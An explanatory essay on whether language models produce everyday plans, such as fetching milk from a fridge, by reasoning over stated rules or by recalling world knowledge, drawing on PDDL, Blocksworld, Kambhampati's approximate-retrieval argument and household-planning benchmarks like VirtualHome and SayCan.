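# Do language models plan everyday tasks by reasoning or by recalling world knowledge?

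## What a planning problem is and where its knowledge comes from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a desired one. The field began around 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own (Aiello and Georgievski, *Introduction to AI Planning*, 2024). The robot, Shakey, moved between locations and pushed objects. In 1971, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote STRIPS, a program that worked out which moves Shakey should make and in what order. Planning researchers still commonly describe actions the way STRIPS did.

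In the 2020s researchers began to give language models the same kind of problem. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Developers first built language models to continue text, as Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) note in *PlanBench*. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers, where it can try out steps and go back on them. The units of this text are called reasoning tokens. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) limited Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to 65,536 of them per task.

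A language model asked how to get milk from a fridge to a table can draw on two kinds of knowledge. World knowledge is what the model learned in training about how things usually work and how people usually do things. A domain description, given in the prompt, lists the available actions, when each is allowed and what each changes. Retrieval means producing all or part of a plan from stored examples and associations, though researchers disagree about how broadly to use the term. Reasoning over the description means producing a plan that depends on the stated rules, so that the plan changes correctly when the rules do.

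### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem involves a set of objects and the properties they can have or lack. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The problem specifies an initial state, a goal (the facts that must hold at the end) and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

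Aiello and Georgievski put this in symbols. A problem is a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩: the possible facts F, the actions O, the initial state I and the goal G. Every action *a* has three lists of facts, pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The action is applicable in a state *s* only if every fact in pre(*a*) belongs to *s*, and taking it produces the state

*s*′ = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*),

which is the old state with the added facts put in and the deleted facts struck out. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones have produced, and the final state contains everything in G. A valid plan may be long-winded. It may look nothing like what a person would do.

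This is the classical form of the problem, which assumes that the planner knows the whole initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless an action changes it. None of these simplifying assumptions holds in a real kitchen, where the carton may be empty or someone else may have moved it. But they make it possible to calculate whether a plan works.

### Milk from a closed fridge

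Suppose the milk is in a closed fridge and someone wants it on the table, with the fridge shut again afterwards. Almost anyone would write the plan from memory, without being told the rules: open the fridge, take out the milk, close the fridge, put the milk on the table. People know many such procedures, and some have been written down. For *VirtualHome* (2018), a simulator of household activities, researchers asked crowdworkers to describe how they do typical things at home, and annotators turned the descriptions into simple step-by-step programs.

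The same plan also follows from a domain description. To keep it short, let the person stand within reach of both fridge and table and carry things in one hand. Four actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | fridge closed, hand empty | fridge open | fridge closed |
| Take the milk from the fridge | milk in fridge, fridge open, hand empty | holding milk | milk in fridge, hand empty |
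| Close the fridge | fridge open | fridge closed | fridge open |
| Put the milk on the table | holding milk | milk on table, hand empty | holding milk |

In the initial state, the milk is in the fridge, the fridge is closed, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the milk on the table and the fridge closed.

Someone who doesn't know what milk is and has never seen a fridge could now derive the plan by working backwards from the goal. Only the fourth action makes "milk on table" true, and it requires holding the milk. The only way to hold the milk is to take it, which requires an open fridge, so someone must open the fridge first. Opening it makes "fridge closed" false, but the goal requires that to be true, so the plan must also include closing the fridge after the milk is out.

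Executing the plan means computing the state after each step:

| Step | Preconditions to check | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | milk in fridge, fridge closed, hand empty |
| 1. Open the fridge | fridge closed, hand empty: both hold | milk in fridge, fridge open, hand empty |
| 2. Take the milk | milk in fridge, fridge open, hand empty: all hold | holding milk, fridge open |
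| 3. Close the fridge | fridge open: holds | holding milk, fridge closed |
| 4. Put the milk on the table | holding milk: holds | milk on table, fridge closed, hand empty |

The last row contains the goal, so the plan is valid. Steps 3 and 4 could also be swapped. The problem description alone determines whether they can or must be. *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulator for household robots, has similar rules, with facts for what is inside each container, what the robot is holding and whether the fridge is open. But its robot can close a fridge only while holding nothing. Under that rule, the remembered plan fails at step 3 because the robot has to put the milk down before closing the fridge.

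### Writing the problem for a machine

Researchers usually write domain descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, introduced it for a planning competition, so that different programs could work on the same problems. In PDDL, taking something out of a container looks like this:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?x ?c)
  :precondition (and (in ?x ?c) (open ?c) (hand-empty))
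  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (in ?x ?c))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The names with question marks are variables. Replacing `?x` with milk and `?c` with fridge gives the second action in the table above, and the same lines also work for a plate and a cupboard. The effect does not include `open`, and in PDDL any fact an effect leaves out stays the same, so the fridge is still open once the milk is in the hand. A domain file holds the actions and the kinds of facts, and a separate task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

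PDDL's designers wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain and to contain no "advice". The rule that a container must be open before something can be taken out of it is physics, while a hint such as "to get at the milk, try opening the fridge" is advice. A full domain description therefore contains everything necessary for finding the plan, but not the plan itself. Such rules can also be written in plain English, as they are in *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models.

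Because the rules are exact, a program called a validator can check a plan by executing it against the domain description, state by state, as in the second table. The usual validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox describe in *VAL* (2004). They built it to check the several thousand plans that competitors produced in the third International Planning Competition. VAL counts a plan as valid if every action can be executed and the final state satisfies the goal, and it can also report what is wrong with a flawed plan. For example, the milk plan without the opening step fails at its first action, taking the milk, because the precondition that the fridge be open is not met.

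Finding a plan is harder than checking one. A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan. In the simplest version, it lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the current state, picks one, computes the new state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. Practical planners also go back and try other choices. The milk problem has only six reachable states, so almost any search will solve it, but larger problems are harder to search. In Aiello and Georgievski's example of loading containers onto trucks, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action "load" has 45 million possible instances.

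A classical planner ignores what names mean, so world knowledge can neither help nor mislead it. If "milk" is changed to "q7" and "fridge" to "zub" throughout the description, the planner still finds a plan, which uses the new names. Corrêa and colleagues point out that replacing every name with a random string does not affect such planners.

### Three blocks, and why order matters

The order of the steps in the milk problem hardly needs thought. Researchers who want to study ordering often use Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. To lift a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The hand can stack a block only onto another clear block.

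Three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious approach is to complete one of these subgoals and then the other, and a lecture from the University of Illinois works through both orders. If the planner starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. B then has to go onto C, but A is on top of B, and moving A away undoes the first subgoal. If the planner starts with B on C, it puts B straight onto C, which is still on A. A is then at the bottom of the pile, and getting it out means taking B off C again.

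Subgoals don't always collide this badly. If all three blocks begin on the table, putting B on C and then A on B works, while the reverse order runs into trouble; lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin set such a case beside this one, where either order fails. The way out is to interleave the two subgoals. The plan in Cardiff University's *Blocks World* notes has six steps:

1. Unstack C from A.
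2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

After a quick reading of the goal, many people might instead write this list: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. It contains the same six actions, and each is sensible and seems to serve the goal. But the list fails at the fifth step, because the hand can't pick up B while A is on it. A reader skimming for plausible steps could easily accept the list, but a validator would reject it.

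### The two jobs in planning

The milk and the blocks are difficult in different ways. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) helps separate them by dividing planning into two jobs. The first is to discover which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes, which takes broad knowledge of the world. The second is to choose and order actions so that every goal has steps supporting it and no step undoes what another needs, which takes close attention to a small set of rules.

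For someone starting without a description, most of the work in the milk problem is writing one. The planner has to know that fridges have doors and that a shut door is in the way. Once the planner knows this, the order of the steps is nearly obvious. In an example from *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024), the everyday remark that a fridge should be open when someone puts a plate in it becomes the formal precondition `(is-open ?rec)`, where `?rec` stands for the receptacle. In the three-block problem, the description is already done, since the rules fit into a few sentences, and all the difficulty is in finding the order of the moves.

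Classical planners do only the second job. A person has to do the first, which can take some care. For example, *SCOPE* (2026) includes a PDDL domain for the *VirtualHome* household that has to record separately which objects a person can open, which of them are currently open, and what the person is holding in each hand. Few people would think to mention these details when writing down how to fetch milk. A language model may have to do both jobs, or only the second if the prompt contains a domain description.

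Both jobs can be done from memory. A recipe stores the actions and their order together, so a cook who knows it by heart has no ordering left to do. The same could be true of a Blocksworld plan that someone has seen often enough. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973), the thesis behind the three-block problem, describes HACKER, a program that could either retrieve a stored procedure or work out a new one. Its "Answer Library" held procedures indexed by the type of problem each one suited. Given a new problem, HACKER first tried to use a procedure from the library. Only if none applied did it write a new one from more general knowledge, and it might then generalize that procedure and add it to the library. Because the library was a distinct part of the program, Sussman could check whether a given plan had been retrieved or newly written. A language model has no separate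 library to inspect, because what it has stored and whatever it uses to work things out are in the same numerical parameters.

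## Why a correct plan does not show how it was made

Sussman could look inside HACKER to see whether a plan had come from its library. Researchers who test a language model usually have only the plan, and for an everyday task that isn't enough to tell whether the model recalled it or reasoned it out.

### Two programs, one milk plan

Two programs could reach the same plan in different ways. One has a stored procedure for getting milk out of a fridge and writes it out whenever a prompt asks for milk, without using the domain description. The other has no stored knowledge of kitchens and derives every step from the description, working backwards from the goal. Given the milk problem with its four actions, both answer "open the fridge, take the milk, close the fridge, put the milk on the table", and a validator accepts the plan from either program.

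In an ordinary kitchen, the rules in the prompt and the knowledge stored in training are confounded: they agree, so a correct plan can't be credited to either. Both programs write this plan with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule, someone who thought them equally likely before seeing the plan should still think so afterward. Testing more ordinary kitchens won't distinguish the programs, as long as the first program has a procedure for each kitchen.

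To tell the programs apart, a tester has to state rules that conflict with the stored procedure, and changing just any rule won't do. In *Habitat 2.0* the robot can close the fridge only with an empty hand, which rules out the plan above. But plenty of people put the milk down before they shut the door. A program that had stored that habit would pass without using the new rule. The safer choice is a pair of rules that no single plan can satisfy:

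| Rule added to the description | Open, take, close, put on table | Open, take, put on table, close |
|---|---|---|
| None | valid | valid |
| The fridge can be closed only with an empty hand | fails at step 3 | valid |
| The milk can go on the table only when the fridge is closed | valid | fails at step 3 |

A longer plan wouldn't satisfy both rules either. Once the milk is picked up, one rule forbids closing the fridge until the milk is put down, and the other forbids putting the milk down until the fridge is closed. So a program that always writes the same plan must fail at least one of the two versions.

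A single failure is also hard to interpret, since the program that derives its plans might have a bug. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines*, a newsletter post, argues that individual failures can't prove that language models don't reason. A pattern of failures is more informative. If a system keeps writing the ordinary kitchen plan whatever rules the prompt contains, the obvious explanation is that it is using a stored procedure.

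### Copies, scripts, cases and approximate retrieval

The stored procedure in this example is a copy, the simplest kind of retrieval. Most people who say that language models retrieve their plans mean retrieval in a looser sense.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) that people handle familiar situations with scripts. A script is a standard sequence of actions for a situation, such as eating in a restaurant, with slots for the people and things involved. Someone who has never been to a particular restaurant still expects to sit down, order, eat and pay. Schank and Abelson reserved the word "plans" for the more general knowledge that people use in new situations, so fetching milk hardly involves planning in their sense.

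A case is one remembered episode, so it is more specific than a script. *CHEF* (Hammond, 1986) describes a cooking program that built new plans out of old ones. The program indexed each successful plan by the goals it met and the problems it avoided. It also stored its failures, indexed by the circumstances that predicted them, so that it could anticipate the same problems later. People also reuse old plans. Kolodner, who studied this kind of reasoning, imagines a host who can't find one main dish that suits all the guests. The host remembers an earlier dinner with the same problem, where the solution was to offer several main dishes, with side dishes that went with all of them.

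"Approximate retrieval", a term from Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is broader still. A database returns exactly the item it stored, whereas *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes a language model as reconstructing a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, mixing material from many places. The model may produce text that nobody has written before, and it can't be relied on to repeat even text it has seen. A new plan can therefore still count as retrieved, so showing that a milk plan appears nowhere in the training data would rule out copying but not approximate retrieval.

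### Kambhampati's argument and how it changed

Kambhampati asked whether language models can do what he calls principled reasoning, or only fake it by giving correct answers from memory and pattern finding. Principled reasoning often requires a search that takes a lot of computation, and he saw nothing in the way these models are trained or used to suggest that they carry one out. He didn't object to shortcuts, which mathematicians use all the time, but he held that taking one isn't reasoning unless you can also establish from first principles that it gives the right answer.

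His example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a candidate who answers it well today has probably read a list of interview questions. The answer is the same in both cases, and a language model has read far more than any candidate.

The argument applies especially to everyday tasks. Kambhampati also divides planning into knowledge and assembly, and he counts standard recipes and past cases as knowledge. He writes that in a common-sense domain, the model may have seen a case so close to the problem that it has nothing left to assemble. When nobody intends to execute the plan directly, as with a general plan for a wedding, the missing assembly may go unnoticed. He mentions travel guidebooks generated largely by language models, which disappointed buyers who had mistaken them for usable plans.

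He also denied that the usual ways of improving the results were evidence of planning. Further training on planning problems and their solutions might produce better guesses, but he argued that it only converted planning into retrieval. If a person keeps prompting until the plan works, he thought, the person is guiding the model to the solution. In his laboratory's tests, asking the model to criticise its own plans made the results worse, because it rejected good plans and approved bad ones.

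The weakest step in the argument is inferring how a model plans from how it was trained. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't determine what computation it will use, and tracking the state might be a good way to predict the next line of a worked plan. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if every success after training counts as retrieval. Kambhampati avoided this by proposing a test. His group renamed the actions and objects in planning problems, which should make retrieval harder without affecting reasoning, and GPT-4's performance fell sharply.

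More than a year later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which solved about half of a set of renamed problems on which earlier models had scored close to zero. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that earlier models could roughly be viewed as approximate retrievers, whereas o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". They thought it was a fundamentally different kind of system. OpenAI had disclosed little about how o1 worked, so they guessed that it might resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but choose pieces of reasoning text instead of moves. They called it "approximate" because nothing guaranteed that its plans were correct. They also remained suspicious of household benchmarks, including *VirtualHome*, where the steps of a task tend to interfere with one another less than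 in classical planning problems.

By April 2025, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam were less sure that reasoning models were a new kind of system. DeepSeek had published the training method for its reasoning model R1, which has the same architecture as an ordinary language model. In training, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Kambhampati et al. (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, called this "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Repeated training gradually builds the results of the program's tests into the model's guesses.

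This training can start only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is below 1%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Kambhampati and his co-authors thought this explained why training has to move towards harder problems in stages. They wrote that it was still unclear whether the resulting models had gone beyond approximate retrieval.

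In July 2026 Kambhampati still placed reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His working hypothesis was that the text a model writes before its answer is like words a person mumbles to jog their memory. The words needn't describe any reasoning, as long as they make the right answer more likely. He didn't dispute what the models had achieved, and said "we are in wondrous times" after an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

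### People plan from memory too

People who use a remembered procedure can still be planning. Most people plan breakfast this way, and a host might plan a dinner by recalling an earlier one. Kambhampati can reply that he objects to using memory only when the planner can't tell whether the result is right. But checking and repairing a remembered plan can take a good deal of reasoning, which makes the boundary between retrieval and reasoning much less sharp.

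A correct plan does not show how it was made, as Kambhampati's own work illustrates. In *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) presented PRIAR, a program that solved new problems by modifying old plans. It stored each plan with an explanation of why the plan worked, recording which steps and facts supported which others. Given a new problem, PRIAR matched the old plan to it, marked the differences and looked for places where the explanation no longer held. It removed steps that no longer had a purpose and added tasks to supply whatever was missing. An ordinary planner then worked out the added tasks.

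Blocksworld shows what such a repair involves. Suppose a planner has stored a plan for building A on B on C when all three blocks start on the table: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B. If C starts on top of A instead, this plan fails at the third step because A isn't clear. The repair has to go at the start: unstack C from A, put it on the table, and then follow the old plan. If the planner waited until just before picking up A, B would already be on C and C would still be on A, so clearing A would mean taking apart the tower it had just begun. Four of the six steps came from memory, but putting the other two in the right place required attention to how the steps interact, which is what Kambhampati means by assembly.

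PRIAR could rely more on memory for some problems and more on planning for others. Kambhampati and Hendler wanted it to reuse whatever parts of an old plan still applied, and to shift smoothly to planning from scratch as the problems became less alike. In their tests, reuse cut the computation needed for planning by up to a factor of 10 to 100. A plan can fall anywhere between a full copy and one that reuses nothing, and no particular number of reused steps marks the point where calling it "retrieved" stops being informative.

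They clearly distinguished CHEF from PRIAR by how each modified an old plan. CHEF used rules that took no account of why the plan had worked, so it could produce incorrect plans and needed a simulator to catch them. PRIAR derived its changes from an explanation of why the plan worked. Kambhampati applied a similar standard to language models 32 years later, when he asked whether a system could establish that its shortcut was right.

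Adapting an old plan isn't reliably easier than making a new one, either. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) compared the two in the worst case and found no provable gain in efficiency from reuse. Adaptation can be strictly harder when the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible. The paper proves that this kind of adaptation is NP-complete for some planning problems that a program can solve from scratch in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). No polynomial-time method is known for NP-complete problems. The result holds even when the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ in a single fact. Finding the best match between an old problem and a new one can also be hard.

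Nebel and Koehler's result concerns worst cases, and fetching milk isn't one. They accepted that reusing plans could save effort in some situations. Their result matters for the broader claim that language models need only adapt plans they remember. A model that could adapt old plans correctly to any new problem would be doing work at least as hard as planning, even if we called it retrieval. The result doesn't show that any language model can do this. On an everyday task, a model may only need to recall a similar plan and make a trivial change.

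### Judging by behaviour or by computation

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as reasoning. Under a behavioural criterion, a system reasons over a description if its plan changes correctly when the rules change. A computational criterion also requires the system to reach the plan in the right way, for example by searching through possible actions or simulating their results.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) scores models only on their behaviour, so the reasons they give don't affect the result. The model receives the rules in ordinary prose, while a hidden PDDL version determines whether each action is allowed, whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any plan exists. The study tested four models, including the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The best combination of model and prompting method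 solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to give the whole plan in advance. Across the study, however, the models recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time. A system that searched every possibility would get both kinds of task right, so even a behavioural test can give reason to doubt that a high success rate comes from such a search.

Behaviour can also make some explanations implausible. In principle, a program could meet the behavioural criterion without any search by storing a finished plan for every possible set of rules and looking up the right one. But the milk problem has six facts and four actions. Each action may require any subset of the facts, which gives 2⁶ possibilities, and may make each fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged, which gives 3⁶. That comes to 46,656 versions of one action and about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ versions of all four. Many of these would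 be useless or absurd, but nobody could store a plan for each of the rest. If a system copes with a wide and unpredictable range of rule changes, it must be computing something from the rules, although its behaviour doesn't show what.

Lawrence and Maasch (2025) argue in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* that a right answer doesn't show that a sound process produced it. They define reasoning as a process in which a system repeatedly applies rules to its existing beliefs and the evidence it has, and every new belief must result from applying a rule. The system may have learned the rules from data, so the definition doesn't exclude neural networks. Reasoning doesn't have to succeed either, since a system can apply its rules exactly and still miss its goal. They call a system that acts like a reasoner without valid reasoning inside it a "reasoning zombie". A perfect zombie, identical to a real reasoner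 in all circumstances, is only a theoretical possibility, but they believe imperfect ones already exist.

A model might also meet the computational criterion only in part. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave language models 1,040 questions about planning problems, of eight types, and asked how many separate abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. In kitchen terms, one is judging whether the milk can be taken now and what would be true afterwards. The other is judging what is reachable at all, and what every successful plan must pass through, such as a moment when the fridge is open. In the statistical model that fitted best, the probability of a correct answer is

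*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability and barely changed the second. Huang and colleagues used fairly small models, none above 27 billion parameters, so the gap may not carry over to the strongest ones. But it suggests that a model could simulate single actions well and still be poor at search.

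Some researchers think the computational question already has an answer. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* treats a language model as a fixed mapping from a context to the probabilities of the next token, and concludes that text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities. That description seems too general to decide the matter, since a classical planner is also a fixed mapping from input to output, yet it searches. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that simulated reasoning does count as reasoning, but accepts that these models lack understanding in the sense of having mental states.

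An experiment in Kambhampati's laboratory is compatible with several positions on whether a model reasoned. His group examined models that other researchers had trained on step-by-step records of search algorithms. One of these, Searchformer, had learned from records of A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of places still to explore. Many of the records these models wrote for new problems were invalid. A record from Searchformer, for instance, might remove an item that had never been on the list. Yet models sometimes reached the right answer after an invalid record. On the behavioural criterion, the right answer counts even if the record is faulty. For Lawrence and Maasch, a right answer after invalid steps is no evidence of reasoning. It is also possible that the model carried out a sound computation in its internal numbers and not in the text.

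The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed are divided in much the same way. None denied that reasoning models produce significant and accurate results, and all accepted that failures found in some models may not occur in the newest. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says the company's model reasons like a human, thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that a black box can be useful when others can verify its results, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But she also wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons, because not every answer can be verified. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

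## Plans made from world knowledge alone

Some of the first studies of planning by language models put no rules in the prompt. They gave the model the name of an everyday task, and it had to supply the rest from what it had learned in training. Such a study can show how well a model knows what actions exist and what they require, which is the first job in planning, but not whether it can reason over a domain description, since it isn't given one. Grading was also a problem in the early studies, because someone had to judge whether a plan was any good.

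### Eighty-eight household tasks

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models contained enough knowledge to act in a household without further training. They used the *VirtualHome* simulator, which supports 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open". Its crowdworker-written activities cover 292 tasks. The researchers set aside 88 for testing and kept the other 204 as a source of examples.

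Each prompt contained one example task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "Get glass of milk". The model continued the text by writing steps for the new task. It had no list of allowed actions, no preconditions and no description of the house.

The researchers scored each plan for executability and correctness. A plan was executable if the simulator could interpret every step and no step violated a precondition, so a plan failed if it included taking milk from a closed fridge. For correctness, ten people answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. Both measures are needed because an executable plan may consist only of walking around the house, and a plan that seems sensible may leave out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge.

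| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex with translation | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 with translation | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

GPT-3's plans satisfied the judges more often than plans written by people. The comparison slightly favored GPT-3, which could write any step, while people had to use a graphical interface that offered only the simulator's actions. Because GPT-3 wasn't limited to those actions, the simulator could run fewer than 8% of its plans. Some of the problems were only in the wording. For example, the simulator has no action for "microwave the chocolate milk", and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV". A low executability score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of everyday tasks.

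The "translation" in the table was the researchers' remedy. They listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows and used a second language model to find the closest match for each step the planner proposed. For a proposed phrase *â* and an allowed step *a*, the score was

*C*(*f*(*â*), *f*(*a*)) + *β* · *P*(*â*),

where *f* turns a phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, *C* measures how similar two such lists are, *P* is the planner's average log probability for the words of the phrase, and *β* sets how much that counts. The program added the best-scoring step to the prompt, and the planner continued from there. The researchers also stopped using the same worked example every time. They picked the stored task whose name was most similar to the new one, so the plan for "Shave" served as the example for "Apply lotion".

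With these changes, the share of executable plans from Codex rose from 18% to 79%. Correctness ratings fell by 10 percentage points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. The translator handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" poorly, and some plans stopped early because the simulator had no suitable action. The falls in correctness are less certain than the rise in executability because the standard errors on the correctness scores are between 5 and 9 points. If the ratings were independent, each fall is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

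Much of the improvement depended on the choice of example. When the researchers went back to a fixed example and kept the other changes, the executability of Codex's plans dropped from 79% to 51%. With a chosen example, the model adapted a similar old plan, much as Hammond's cooking program did. Some of the knowledge in the final plans therefore came from the prompt and not from the model's training.

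GPT-2, one of the smallest models, produced executable plans five times as often as GPT-3, but most of them repeated the worked example, which was for a different task. This is plain retrieval, yet executability alone would count it as success. GPT-2's plans were also shorter, averaging 4.2 steps against GPT-3's 9.7, and a shorter plan has fewer preconditions to violate.

### What the robot can do

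A plan for a real robot also has to suit the robot. Told "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice for a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by never letting the model write freely. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed set of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge". A Google language model, PaLM, gives the probability of each description as the next step. A separately trained component estimates the chance that the robot could carry out that skill in its current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

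score = *p*(description | instruction) × *p*(success | current state).

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, the system adds that step to the prompt, and the process repeats until the best option is "done".

Human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans for 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. They accepted 67% without the filter and 74% from a version resembling Huang's translation method. The filter mattered most for 11 instructions whose correct plan depended on what the robot had already done, such as "Put the coke on the counter" given at different stages of completion. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the filter and 18% without it.

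The filter effectively checked preconditions in PaLM's place. PaLM's suggestions didn't have to reflect the fact that a gripper must be empty before it can pick something up, because the filter would give that skill a low chance of success when the gripper was full. But the filter evaluates only the next step, so it can't detect that a feasible action will get in the way later. In the three-block problem, it wouldn't rule out putting A on B too early.

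One of SayCan's demonstrations resembles the milk problem under the *Habitat 2.0* rule. The robot had only one arm, so to fetch rice chips from a drawer it put the chips on the counter, closed the drawer and picked the chips up again. Raters accepted all its plans for 21 drawer requests. PaLM may have ordered the steps by following an example, because when Ahn and colleagues added the drawer skills, they also added an example using them to the prompt.

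### Forgiving judges

Valmeekam and colleagues objected to this kind of evidence because a plan made without a domain description isn't meant for any particular executor, and human judges tend to give "the benefit of doubt" to a plan that sounds right but wouldn't run. They also argued, as Kambhampati later did about wedding plans, that many of the tasks pose hardly any sequencing problem. When they stated the rules and checked the plans with VAL, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid.

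There is good evidence for the first objection. Huang and colleagues noted that judges sometimes accepted plans with missing steps because they skipped over the obvious steps too. For the task "Go to sleep", for example, GPT-2 wrote only "Go to bed". *PLASMA* (Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2023) gives a better example. It tested models on planning under unusual conditions, such as brushing all your teeth when you are out of toothpaste. One model's plan was to locate a store that sells toothpaste, purchase toothpaste, drive to the store, and purchase toothpaste. Annotators rated this plan as good, but even a simple validator rule that you must be in a shop before buying things there would have rejected it at the first purchase.

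Ratings also vary between studies. Brahman and colleagues ran Huang's method with GPT-3 on the same 88 tasks, and their judges rated only 18% of the plans correct, compared with 66% in the original study. The two sets of judges gave similar ratings to plans written by people (67% and 70%). The rerun might have produced worse plans, though about as many were executable as before. The 48-point gap makes it hard to treat either figure as a measurement of planning ability. Brahman's annotators also scored free-text plans for 250 everyday goals, and GPT-3 averaged 4.84 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.57 for human writers. It also scored higher for the order of its steps. Given the toothpaste plan, it isn't clear how many of those plans would work.

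Huang and colleagues asked only what knowledge they could extract from a model, and a plan can reveal knowledge even if the model did no search to produce it. They used judges to evaluate the plans, but their simulator also enforced preconditions. SayCan executed its plans on a physical robot, which completed 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

This defence doesn't deal with the second objection, because a plan can pass every check in the simulator even if its steps come in an order so familiar that nobody needs to work it out. Huang's simulator checked only whether the steps could be carried out, so whether they accomplished the task remained a matter of opinion.

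### Checking the final state

Huang and colleagues saw no practical way to check correctness automatically because household tasks are so open-ended. Even programs that two people wrote for the same task never overlapped by more than 49% on the researchers' measure. Later benchmarks avoid this problem by defining each goal as a set of facts that software can check after the last step.

In *Structured Self-Consistency*, Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested two small models this way on 338 *VirtualHome* tasks. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 32% of them and OpenPangu-7B in 14%. When each model wrote five answers and a program chose the most common well-formed one, the success rates rose to 36% and 33%. This wasn't quite a test of world knowledge alone, because the prompt stated a few physical rules, including that the character must be next to an object before using it.

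The same models did badly when asked to write down the preconditions and effects of actions. Qwen scored 16% on a measure that combines the share of its entries that were right with the share of the right entries it found. So it could often carry out a task using actions whose rules it couldn't state. This fits a model that has stored procedures rather than rules, but the evidence is weak. Badly formatted answers counted as wrong, and voting raised the score to 44%, so formatting probably caused some of the errors.

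Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a higher success rate in *TESS*, on a new *VirtualHome* benchmark they built with goals that a program can check. They tested an updated version of Huang's method, in which the model receives a full description of the objects in the house and their positions, and reasons step by step before writing the plan. It completed 75.5% of the tasks in the main test set and 73.4% in a set with kinds of task absent from the benchmark's training data, but only 46.0% in a set with objects absent from that data. The method involved no training on that data, so the last set may just have been harder.

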